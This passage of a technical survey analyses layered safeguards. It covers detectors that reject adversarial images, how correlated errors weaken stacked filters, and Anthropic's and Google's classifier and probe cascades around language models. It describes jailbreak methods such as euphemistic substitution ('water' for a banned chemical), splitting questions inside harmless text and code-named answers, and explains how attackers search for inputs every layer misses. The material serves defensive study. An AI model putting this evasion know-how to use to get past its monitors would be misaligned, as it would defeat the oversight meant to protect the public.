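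Chen and colleagues prove a general version for two classes. If the system rejects everything within δε of the classifier's boundary, its risk at α is at most the classifier's ordinary robust risk at the larger of two radii, (α + δ)ε and (1 − δ)ε. The best choice of δ makes the radii equal, at (1 + α)ε/2. At α = 0 this is Tramèr's ε/2. At α = 1/2, which requires correct labels up to half the budget, it is 3ε/4. At α = 1 it is the full ε, so the reject option brings no advantage.

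Chen and colleagues put this into practice with consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). For each incoming image, CPR runs ten steps of projected gradient descent to look for a nearby image with a different label, and rejects the incoming image if it finds one. On CIFAR-10 the search radius is 0.0055, or about 1.4/255, which they chose so that CPR rejects about 5% of correctly labelled clean images. Tramèr's detector for a budget of 8/255 would need a radius of 4/255 and would reject far more of these images.

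They tested CPR with attacks that search for barely altered images it rejects and attacks that search for wrong labels stable enough to pass. The table shows the total robust loss on CIFAR-10 for classifiers trained with a budget of 8/255. TRADES is another form of adversarial training, and α₀ is the fraction of the budget within which a rejection incurs the full loss.

| System | 8/255, α₀ = 0 | 8/255, α₀ = 0.1 | 16/255, α₀ = 0.1 |
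|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, rejects low confidence | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.895 |
| TRADES, rejects low confidence | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.849 |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 0.723 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Sheikholeslami and colleagues | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.905 |
| Pang and colleagues' rejector | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.887 |
| Adversarial training with CPR | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.829 |
| TRADES with CPR | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.781 |

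A tenth of the smaller budget (8/255) is 0.8/255, less than one step in a colour value. Penalising rejections of such tiny changes hardly affects most systems, but it makes confidence-calibrated training fail on almost every image. Across all the rejection penalties that Chen and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, CPR's loss was at least 12.8% lower than the best competitor's at 8/255 and at least 7.3% lower at 16/255.

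The gain depends on a low penalty for rejecting images with large changes. If every rejection counts as an error, the accuracy of adversarial training with CPR falls from about 57% to 44% or less. On MNIST, where small changes are easy to classify, CPR did worse than simple confidence thresholds under one of the penalties that fall gradually as the change grows. CPR also needs ten forward and backward passes per image, while a plain classifier needs one forward pass.

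Chen and colleagues tested their own defence, but they used a stronger attack than a standard suite. Accuracy was 60.7% under AutoAttack alone and 57.4% under their tailored attack.

### Where the theorem does not apply

Tramèr's proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and some attacks have no such distance. In a patch attack, the attacker may overwrite one contiguous block of pixels, and the natural measure of the change is the size of that block. This measure violates the triangle inequality because the smallest block that covers two small patches in opposite corners is the whole picture.

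Counting the characters inserted, deleted or replaced gives a true distance between texts, so a detector that is robust to a few such edits yields a classifier that is robust to half as many. The theorem gives no bound for an attacker who rewrites a request freely, because the number of edits is then unlimited.

The theorem also allows that efficient detectors may be easier to build than efficient classifiers. For some artificial data, learning a robust classifier is computationally hard under standard cryptographic assumptions. A fast detector for such data would contradict neither the theorem nor this hardness result, because the classifier built from it could still be very slow.

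The theorem also assumes a system that is fixed before the attack and judges one input at a time. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues drop this assumption in *Two Heads are Better than One* (2023) and use Tramèr's converse to build a defence. In their setting, called transduction, the system sees the whole batch of unlabelled test images, altered or not, before it labels any of them, and can adapt its classifier to them.

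Their proof combines it with rejection. Suppose an attacker moves a clean image by at most ε, and take the intermediate point a third of the way from the clean image to the altered one. The system looks for a classifier whose label is constant within ε/3 of the intermediate point, and rejects any input within ε/3 of the classifier's boundary. If it accepts the altered image, the label is also constant within ε/3 of that image. The two regions touch or overlap, so their labels agree, and the answer is right whenever the classifier is right at the intermediate point.

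The guarantee for combining transduction with rejection requires some classifier to be robust at 2ε/3, whereas the known guarantee for transduction alone requires robustness at 2ε. The number of training examples sufficient for the combined guarantee grows linearly with the complexity of the set of classifiers, while the corresponding bound for rejection alone grows exponentially. However, the system may fail to find a suitable classifier because it doesn't have the clean images and so must search for one that is robust over a larger region.

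With a practical version of their method, Palumbo and colleagues report 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier. This comparison favors their method because it can reject inputs. The fairer benchmark, by Tramèr's rule of halving the budget, is an ordinary classifier at 4/255, and the best of those had already reached about 79%. Their result is therefore plausible, but it doesn't show that transduction and rejection together do better than we would expect from rejection alone under the theorem.

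The theorem does not cover monitors that pool many queries, such as batch tests and stateful detection. A batch test that detects changes of 4/255 almost perfectly does not imply that a classifier robust at 2/255 exists, because the test does not label or reject individual images.

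## How the errors of several layers combine

A pipeline's error rates depend on the rule that combines its layers' verdicts and on how often the layers err on the same input. If a pipeline blocks every request that either of two filters flags, and each filter misses 10% of harmful requests, the pipeline can miss anywhere from none to 10% of them. These rates are averages, so they don't reliably predict how often an attacker will succeed by searching for a request that every layer misses.

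### Blocking on any flag, or only on agreement

Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and runs two filters. Each filter misses 10% of the harmful requests and flags 1% of the legitimate ones. The service can block a request if at least one filter flags it (the any-flag rule) or only if both do (the all-flag rule).

We assume for now that the errors are independent, meaning that an error by one filter doesn't change the chance of an error by the other on the same request. Under the any-flag rule, a harmful request gets through with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and a legitimate one triggers a flag with probability 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. Under the all-flag rule, the service catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of harmful requests and blocks 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of legitimate ones.

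| System | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two filters, any-flag rule | 99 | about 19,900 | 0.5% |
| Two filters, all-flag rule | 81 | about 100 | 45% |

If people review every alarm and spend a minute on each, the any-flag rule requires about 333 hours of work, and one alarm in 200 is genuine. The all-flag rule requires three hours, and nearly half of the alarms are genuine, but reviewers never see 19 harmful requests. Adding a third filter of the same kind under the any-flag rule would reduce the expected number of missed harmful requests from 1 to 0.1 and add almost 10,000 false alarms.

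As with a single monitor, few alarms are genuine because harmful requests are rare. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, the share of alarms that are genuine under the any-flag rule would rise to a third.

A cascade applies the all-flag rule in sequence, as some filters around language models do. The second filter examines only what the first one flagged, here 10,089 requests out of a million, so it can be much slower and more expensive. But it never examines the harmful requests that the first filter misses, so operators have a reason to make the first filter more sensitive. If the first filter missed 2% of harmful requests and flagged 10% of legitimate ones, the cascade would catch 88 harmful requests with about 1,000 false alarms, but the second filter would have to examine 100,088 requests.

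### When the filters make the same mistakes

The 1% joint miss rate holds only if the layers fail independently. Arguments for layers often rely on multiplying failure rates in this way. Five independent safeguards that each fail 1% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives this figure, then discusses correlated failures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also states the product rule with independence as its condition.

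Without that condition, the two filters' joint miss rate can be anywhere from 0, if they never miss the same request, to 10%, if they miss exactly the same ones. Their false alarms can also overlap to any degree.

| Overlap of errors | Any-flag rule: caught | Any-flag rule: false alarms | All-flag rule: caught | All-flag rule: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 19,998 | 80 | 0 |
| Independent | 99 | about 19,900 | 81 | about 100 |
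| Complete | 90 | 9,999 | 90 | 9,999 |

If two filters make exactly the same errors, adding the second changes nothing under either rule. Shared misses hurt the any-flag rule but help the all-flag rule, and shared false alarms have the opposite effects.

For two filters with miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, the exact joint miss rate is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

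where ρ is the correlation between their misses. In the example this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so a correlation of 0.43 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 4.9%.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found correlations of about this size between language models. The layers tested were a set of 174 text patterns and four language models acting as judges. They screened 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database, of which 560 should be blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions, and 5.2% got past both, where independence would predict 1.1%. The text patterns alone missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both the patterns and one of these two judges, close to the predicted 1.4%.

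Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the layers' geometric mean miss rate. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks, and together miss 5%, count as ln 0.05 / ln 0.1 = 1.3 layers. Pairs of judges counted as 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the text patterns combined with one judge counted as 1.9 to 2.1.

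The second result is encouraging, but it rests on few joint misses (seven for the pair above), and Yang's statistical test did not establish independence. On an outside collection of risky shell scripts, where every layer missed most cases, patterns were also paired with a judge, and their misses were only about midway between complete overlap and independence. None of these tests included attempts to evade the layers.

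The figures also depend on what happens to cases that a layer refers to a person. One judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions for human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counted as a catch and 9.8% if it didn't. If nobody is available to review referrals, the higher figure applies.

### Where shared errors come from

Classifiers can make the same errors because they learned from similar data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that classifiers trained on separate samples of the same kind of data pick up similar brittle features, which are patterns that predict the label but change under tiny alterations to the input. An input crafted to fool one classifier then often fools another that relies on the same features.

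Layers share more errors when they have the same base model or developer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. In another set of 349 models, those from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after allowing for these factors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with accuracy among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers.

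These studies measure which wrong answer two models choose, but two filters that wrongly pass a request always give the same wrong answer. The studies therefore suggest that filters built on such models will share misses, but don't show how often. In Yang's more direct measurements, a judge from another company overlapped with the others about as much as judges from the same company overlapped with each other.

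Majority voting also suffers when models make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option and could outvote those that were right. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that many high-risk errors of three-model ensembles were unanimous.

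Filters that examine the same part of a conversation also miss some of the same attacks. Two filters that examine only a user's latest message will both miss a harmful request spread over several messages, however the filters were trained. A filter that examines the model's answer may catch the request.

Even filters with nothing in common can miss the same requests, because some requests are harder than others. Suppose 80 of the 100 harmful requests are so obvious that no filter misses them, and each filter has a 50% chance of missing each of the other 20, independently of the other filter. Each filter then misses 10 requests on average, including 5 that both miss, as with Yang's pair of judges. Yang estimates that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts referrals. Shared difficulty may also be one reason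 independently written programs fail on the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents wrote 48 versions of one program, using 23 models and three programming languages, and many failures still coincided.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) checked for this effect with seven safeguards around a small language model. They attacked each safeguard separately with the same 100 harmful requests, reworded to suit it. For the 15 pairs that did not include the strongest safeguard, the correlation between the requests that got through was 0.49 to 0.65. But two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. The difficulty of the requests explained 71% of the association between safeguards, so an operator who looked only at the raw correlations would wrongly conclude that particular pairs of safeguards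 share a weakness.

### When someone chooses the input

In a simple example, a harmful request has ten possible wordings. Two filters each miss three of them, and only one wording gets past both. A randomly chosen wording therefore gets past the any-flag rule 10% of the time, close to the 9% (0.3 × 0.3) expected if the filters' errors were independent. An attacker who can try all ten wordings always succeeds, and needs 5.5 tries on average if they try them in random order.

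If the filters missed three wordings each but none in common, the attacker would always fail, although each filter would be as accurate as before. A determined attacker's success depends on whether some input gets past every layer and how hard that input is to find. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) describes the same condition for images, where an alteration has to fall where the ensemble members' weaknesses overlap. Real requests can be worded in far more than ten ways, so an input that every layer misses probably exists, and the defender's realistic aim is to make it hard to find.

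A layer's miss rate also depends on which attack the attacker chooses, so a rate measured on one attack may not hold for another. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, a filter that flags improbable text blocked every request that ended in a certain string of odd characters, but none of the 100 fluently worded attacks. Their strongest safeguard, a language model trained to recognise harmful requests, let one kind of attack succeed 3% of the time. An attack in which another language model reworded the requests succeeded against the same safeguard 19% of the time, with a thirtieth of the search effort.

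Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure can simply keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 1%, the joint miss rate from the worked example, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of getting at least one past every layer. Reducing $p$ to 0.1% lowers this chance to 18%, but 2,000 attempts raise it to 86%. The formula applies only if the attempts differ, because resending identical text to a filter that always gives the same verdict achieves nothing. An attacker who learns from each rejection may need far fewer attempts.

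### When hardening one layer helps

Suppose the operator retrains filter A, so that it catches a set $R$ of harmful inputs it used to miss, but starts to miss a set $N$ that it used to catch. Filter B stays the same and misses the set $M_B$. Under the any-flag rule, the joint miss rate changes from $J$ to

$$J' = J - P(R\cap M_B)+P(N\cap M_B)$$

where $P$ is the share of harmful inputs in a set. Only inputs that B misses appear in the formula. If A and B each miss ten requests, five of them in common, retraining that halves A's misses can have very different effects. It stops all five shared misses if those are the ones it fixes, and none if it fixes only requests that B already caught.

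Yang found that adding text patterns for cloud services cut the pattern layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but did not improve the pipeline as a whole, because groups of three judges already stopped every additional case the layer caught. By contrast, a crude list of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of harmful actions still caught a few that the judges had missed, if referrals count as misses.

The same reasoning applies to a hardened classifier with a monitor behind it. The frequency monitor of Lorenz and colleagues already caught every AutoAttack image at 8/255, so a classifier that resisted those images would have added no protection against that attack. A hardened classifier would have helped at 1/255, where some images fooled both the classifier and the monitor.

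In a cascade the condition is reversed. The pipeline benefits when A stops missing requests that B flags, because the cascade blocks a request only when both layers flag it. In the example with five shared misses, the cascade catches 85 of 100 requests. Fixing A on the five requests that only A misses raises this to 90, while fixing A on the five shared misses leaves it at 85.

Hardening several classifiers in the same way may also make their errors more alike. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 image networks and tested, on a selection of them, whether images crafted to fool one network also fool others. Images crafted on adversarially trained networks cut the average accuracy of other such networks to 13.16%, while images crafted on ordinary networks left it at 48.09%. An attacker who has one robust network can therefore considerably reduce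 the accuracy of another without access to it.

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that changes as large as 16/255 can spoil an image for many networks that have no particular weakness in common. With a limit of 4/255, they still found that attacks transfer within families of defences. Images crafted against one purifier, a component that tries to remove alterations before classification, defeated other purifiers 80.4% of the time on average. They did not test detectors, but expect them to behave more like ordinary classifiers. A robust classifier and a different kind of monitor might therefore share fewer errors than two robust classifiers, but these experiments don't show this.

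### From weak ensembles to diverse ones

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether several weak defences against crafted images combine into a strong one. They tested three combinations against an attacker with full knowledge and found successful alterations for every image they tried.

He et al. combined three separately developed detectors on CIFAR-10 and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. The attacker needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.11 without detectors and only 0.18 with all three, which is still too small to notice. They also crafted images against each detector alone and checked how often those images fooled the others.

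| Images crafted against | Fool Gong's detector | Fool Metzen's detector | Fool Feinman's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The density monitor of Feinman and colleagues added almost nothing to the detectors of Gong and of Metzen, since images that fooled either detector nearly always fooled the monitor too. But the Gong and Metzen detectors each stopped about half of the images crafted against the other. Warren He and colleagues see transfer, where images crafted against one detector also fool another, as a reason for the ensemble's weakness. It can't be the whole reason, because a search against all three detectors at once succeeded even though images often failed to transfer between the Gong and Metzen detectors.

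The other two combinations used parts designed to complement each other. Feature squeezing compares the classifier's output on an image with its output on two simplified copies, one with fewer colours and one with smoothed pixels. On MNIST, evading the combination required a 23% larger change to the image than evading colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 it required a smaller change, 0.60 instead of 0.95, which suggests that the search against colour reduction alone had missed smaller changes that would have worked. An ensemble of specialist classifiers, each trained on a subset of the digits, increased the required change on MNIST by 81%.

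*ATHENA* (2020) trains many classifiers on differently transformed images and combines their outputs, for example by majority vote. It argues that two or three transformations can't resist every attack, but a large and varied collection can make up for the weaknesses of its members.

Other researchers trained the ensemble members to differ. Early methods encouraged members to assign different probabilities to the wrong classes, or penalised them when their gradients pointed the same way. *DVERGE* (2020) argues that earlier measures of diversity were not very effective. It identifies the features that make each member vulnerable, trains the others to avoid them, and reports that attacks then hardly transferred between members. *TRS* (2021) adds a theory of when attacks transfer and a method based on it, which *Learning from Peers* (2025) summarises as making the members' gradients perpendicular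 and their outputs smooth. *Two is Better than One* (2025) selects the members of a small ensemble by a score that is high when attacks that defeat one member tend to fail against the others.

Low transfer protects against an attacker who can practise on only one member. An attacker with access to the whole ensemble can search for an alteration that fools all members at once, as He and colleagues did. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked a more recent ensemble with such access. The ensemble combines a network's inner layers at several noisy image resolutions, and the attack cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 62% to 11%.

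Layers around language models can add less protection than expected simply because some of them do almost nothing. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same 800 attack prompts through each of their seven safeguards, four of them each passed at least 770 prompts unchanged. The safeguards still led to refusals of harmless requests worded to resemble harmful ones. When they ran separately, at least one safeguard led to a refusal for 60% of these requests, though the worst single safeguard did so for only 39%. The combined figure would have been 81% if their errors were independent, so the false alarms overlapped. But when all seven ran together, the rate was 83%, because some safeguards change what later ones receive.

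### What layers are still good for

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent, overlapping layers so that others still work when one fails, but cautions that this is unlikely to be enough on its own. Many people send a harmful request only once, in the first wording that occurs to them, and average miss rates are the right measure of how well filters stop them. If each filter misses ten in a hundred of these people and the filters' errors are independent, adding a second filter under the any-flag rule reduces the number who get through to one in a hundred.

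Layers also increase the number of attempts needed by attackers who do search. An attacker who succeeds 10% of the time needs ten attempts on average, and one who succeeds 1% of the time needs 100. The extra failures give the operator time to respond, if a person or an automated system acts on them. Suppose the service suspends an account at its tenth flag. An attacker facing one filter that misses 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding before the suspension. With two such filters that err independently, under the any-flag rule, the chance falls to 10%. With two filters that both miss the same attempt 5% of the time, like Yang's judges, it is 40%.

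A limit of ten flags would suspend legitimate users after about 500 requests on average, since the any-flag rule flags 2% of their requests. The operator therefore has to count flags over a limited period, or have a person check the account before suspending it. Attackers can also spread their attempts over several accounts, as they can against stateful detection.

A second layer also protects against accidental faults, but the combination rule determines which kind. If a faulty update stops one filter from flagging anything, the any-flag rule still catches 90 of the 100 harmful requests, while the all-flag rule catches none. If the fault makes the filter flag everything, the any-flag rule blocks all one million requests, while the all-flag rule blocks only the 10,089 that the working filter flags.

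## Filters placed around language models

Operators place several filters around a language model because training it to refuse harmful requests does not reliably stop it from answering them. The filters differ mainly in which text they check and when. Anthropic and Google have both found that a first filter that uses very little compute works well if it can send doubtful cases to one that uses more.

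### One request and six checks

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to purify a banned chemical and tells it to call the chemical "water" in its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists such substitutions among the most successful strategies in a public test of the company's filters. The request may go through six checks. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word, and activations are the numbers that a model's layers compute as it processes text.

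| Check | Reads | Returns | Cost | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | the request | block or pass | one pass over the request | harm that shows only in the answer |
| The model's own refusal | the whole conversation | an answer or a refusal | none beyond training | requests worded to get around that training |
| Output classifier | the answer so far | a score after every token | one pass over the answer | meanings that depend on the request |
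| Probe | the model's activations | a score after every token | almost none | harm that leaves no clear trace in the activations |
| Second-stage classifier | exchanges that the first stage flags | a more accurate verdict | high per exchange | everything the first stage passes |
| Account review | one user's flags over time | an investigation or suspension | staff time | attempts that never raise a flag, or that come from many accounts |

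The input classifier can block the example because its input includes the instruction to rename the chemical. It has less evidence to detect if the user scatters the question across a long document. If the request passes, the model may still refuse. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, OpenAI reports that in its own tests Astra handled unsafe requests better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused fewer harmless ones.

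If the model answers, a classifier that reads only the answer receives what looks like advice on purifying water. A probe may still flag the exchange, since the model has to represent what "water" stands for. Account review comes last and works like the stateful detection described earlier. Anthropic suggests looking more closely at users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and updating the classifiers if one of them has found a weakness.

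The compute needed for each check depends on how much text it reads and writes. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chatbot and found an average of 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens, so an input classifier reads about 32 times as much text as an output classifier. A model that writes out its reasoning before each verdict needs even more compute. On the same sample, such a model wrote about 233 tokens about the request and 250 about the answer, which together come to about four fifths of the answer's length. This is a good reason to save it for the second stage.

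### Training classifiers from written rules

Sharma and colleagues built an input classifier and an output classifier to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. They focused on these because a non-expert who wanted to build a weapon would need many correct answers and could not tell them from wrong ones.

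The training data starts from a "constitution", which here means two lists of topics in plain language. For chemical weapons, the harmful list covers obtaining, producing and dispersing the most dangerous agents. The harmless list covers topics such as household chemicals, cooking and school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues turn the lists into training examples in four steps:

1. A version of Claude without refusal training writes questions on every topic in both lists, and answers to them.
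2. Another language model removes the cases in which the first one refused anyway.
3. Automatic rewriting multiplies the examples through translation, paraphrase, known jailbreak styles and combinations of these.
4. The model without refusal training reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks.

The company adds harmless questions from contractors to limit false alarms. If a new kind of misuse becomes a concern, the company can edit the lists and generate new data without collecting examples by hand.

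The input classifier is a language model that classifies a request by predicting the next word after it. It also learns to block requests that set up an encoding for the answer. The output classifier runs while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen, so after each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

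Stopping is final, which affects how the classifier should learn. Suppose the estimates after three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.6. The system stops at the second token, even though the third estimate would have cleared the answer. What matters in use is therefore the highest estimate so far. Training on that alone is unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then affects the weights. Sharma and colleagues mix the two quantities:

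$$p_T=(1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_T)+\omega\max_{\tau\le T}\sigma(z_\tau)$$

Here $z_T$ is the raw score after token $T$, and σ converts it to a probability. The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training. At ω = 0.5, the value after the third token in the example is 0.45.

An output classifier can stop an answer after harmful text has already been shown. Sharma and colleagues checked 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, cutting each blocked answer at the point where the system would have stopped it. In 117 cases, or 1.17%, the part already shown was harmful.

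### How the first version held up

The automated tests used synthetic jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, including some techniques that were absent from the training data. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate for ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000. They also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

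Human testers had earlier attacked a stricter prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for practical use. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They estimate that 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,200 to 7,400). None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of a model without safeguards. At full detail, the best report answered five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. A programming error let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged a response.

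When tested on a random tenth of the participants' prompts, a model without refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Refusal training reduced this rate only to 14%, while the input classifier reduced it to 2% and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The 16% is low because many participants had changed the meaning of the question to get past the filters, so even an unguarded model gave nothing harmful.

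In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts over roughly 3,700 hours. Four participants got through all eight questions, all in the last two days. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Participants could see at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have had to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though a company under real attack could have updated them.

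The programmer Simon Willison objected to the original target of a single universal jailbreak because an attack that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Nine of the reports on the prototype described such attacks, with answers to more than six questions in at least half the detail.

Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how much classifiers help when they only partly succeed. They assume that an attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. They also assume that, with the classifiers in place, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer and a 40% chance of getting a half-detailed one. The chance of completing a step is then 77%, and the chance of completing a 50-step process falls from about 8% to about two in a million. They caution that this is only an illustration.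 The model assumes the steps are independent, and a person who fails at one step can often ask again.

### Reading the answer together with the request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further tests that found two weaknesses in the Anthropic system. Attackers could get a harmful question past the input classifier by splitting it into pieces inside harmless text. They could also get the answer past the output classifier by having the model use code names. Both tricks make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The gap between these results worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find a trick that reduces the model's abilities less.

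The remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the request first and then reads the answer in light of it. In the example, it can connect the advice about "water" with the instruction to use that name. The existing kind of input classifier worked well for this without special training. But a larger model now had to read every answer, which increased computation by half.

A smaller classifier placed in front of the larger one reduced compute by passing on only the traffic it flagged. The small classifier uses a third as much compute as the large one. If it reads everything and passes on 10%, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the large one on all traffic. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, so any large further saving had to come from there, and a probe replaced the small classifier.

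The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
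| Small, then large exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system uses a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone, and about a twenty-eighth as much as the separate classifiers. If the separate classifiers still added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as the 2025 version did, the last system would add less than 1%.

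The fall in refusals is smaller than Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of their 0.05% with the 2025 paper's 0.38% suggests. Their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and the cascade without a probe refused less than the one with it. They measured the 0.05% in December 2025 by running the filters on real traffic without acting on the verdicts. Some of the flagged requests may have been real attacks, so the false-positive rate could be even lower. Nobody knows how many harmful requests in that traffic the filters missed.

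The evidence that the newer systems are more robust is weaker than the evidence that they use less compute. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and rewards during the testing. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems, but experts outside the reward programme found some for the cascade of two classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

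### How a probe reads a conversation

A probe reuses activations that the language model already computes. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token. Unlike that classifier, a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on.

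To keep a single odd token from raising an alarm, the probe averages its scores over 16 tokens during training:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\big(W^{\top}\psi_{t-k}+b\big)$$

where $\psi_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, and $W$ and $b$ are the learned weights and offset.

The training labels are a further difficulty, because each applies to a whole exchange. An answer that turns harmful halfway through carries the label "harmful" from its first word, so ordinary training would teach the probe to distrust harmless introductions. Cunningham and colleagues weight the loss at each token by

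$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

If the average score is −3 in the introduction and 4 in the harmful part, a token in the harmful part counts about 1,100 times as much as one in the introduction. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts nearly all the weight on the highest score, which heavily penalizes a false alarm. Averaging and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and combining them lowered it most.

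The probe alone missed roughly 1.4% of attacks in a set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing. It did better than the small classifier and nearly as well as the large one, but flagged more harmless science questions. Its scores were less correlated with the large classifier's than the small classifier's were, which fits the finding in the previous section that layers of different kinds share fewer errors. Combining the probe with the large classifier gave the best result, but Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for all the combinations using the test data, which slightly inflates the results for each.

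In the final system, the probe can only escalate an exchange to the exchange classifier, which it does when its score passes a threshold. The system then blocks the exchange if 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's is high enough. A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give −0.25, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a moderately high probe score. The probe escalated 5.5% of ordinary traffic, and the system would have blocked about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

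### First stages at Google and OpenAI

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Filters for these requests now matter a great deal. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and turn them into working attacks, which puts it at the company's "critical" level. These requests are also hard to filter because they resemble ordinary programming and security work.

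Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes that read only the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, but users also send prompts of up to a million tokens. A probe that averages scores over all tokens fails on these long prompts. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is still about −1. A probe that uses the highest token score instead raises false alarms, because a few of a million harmless tokens will score high by chance. One such probe missed no attacks in long prompts but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts.

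The selected probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. The table compares it with a simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to act as a judge.

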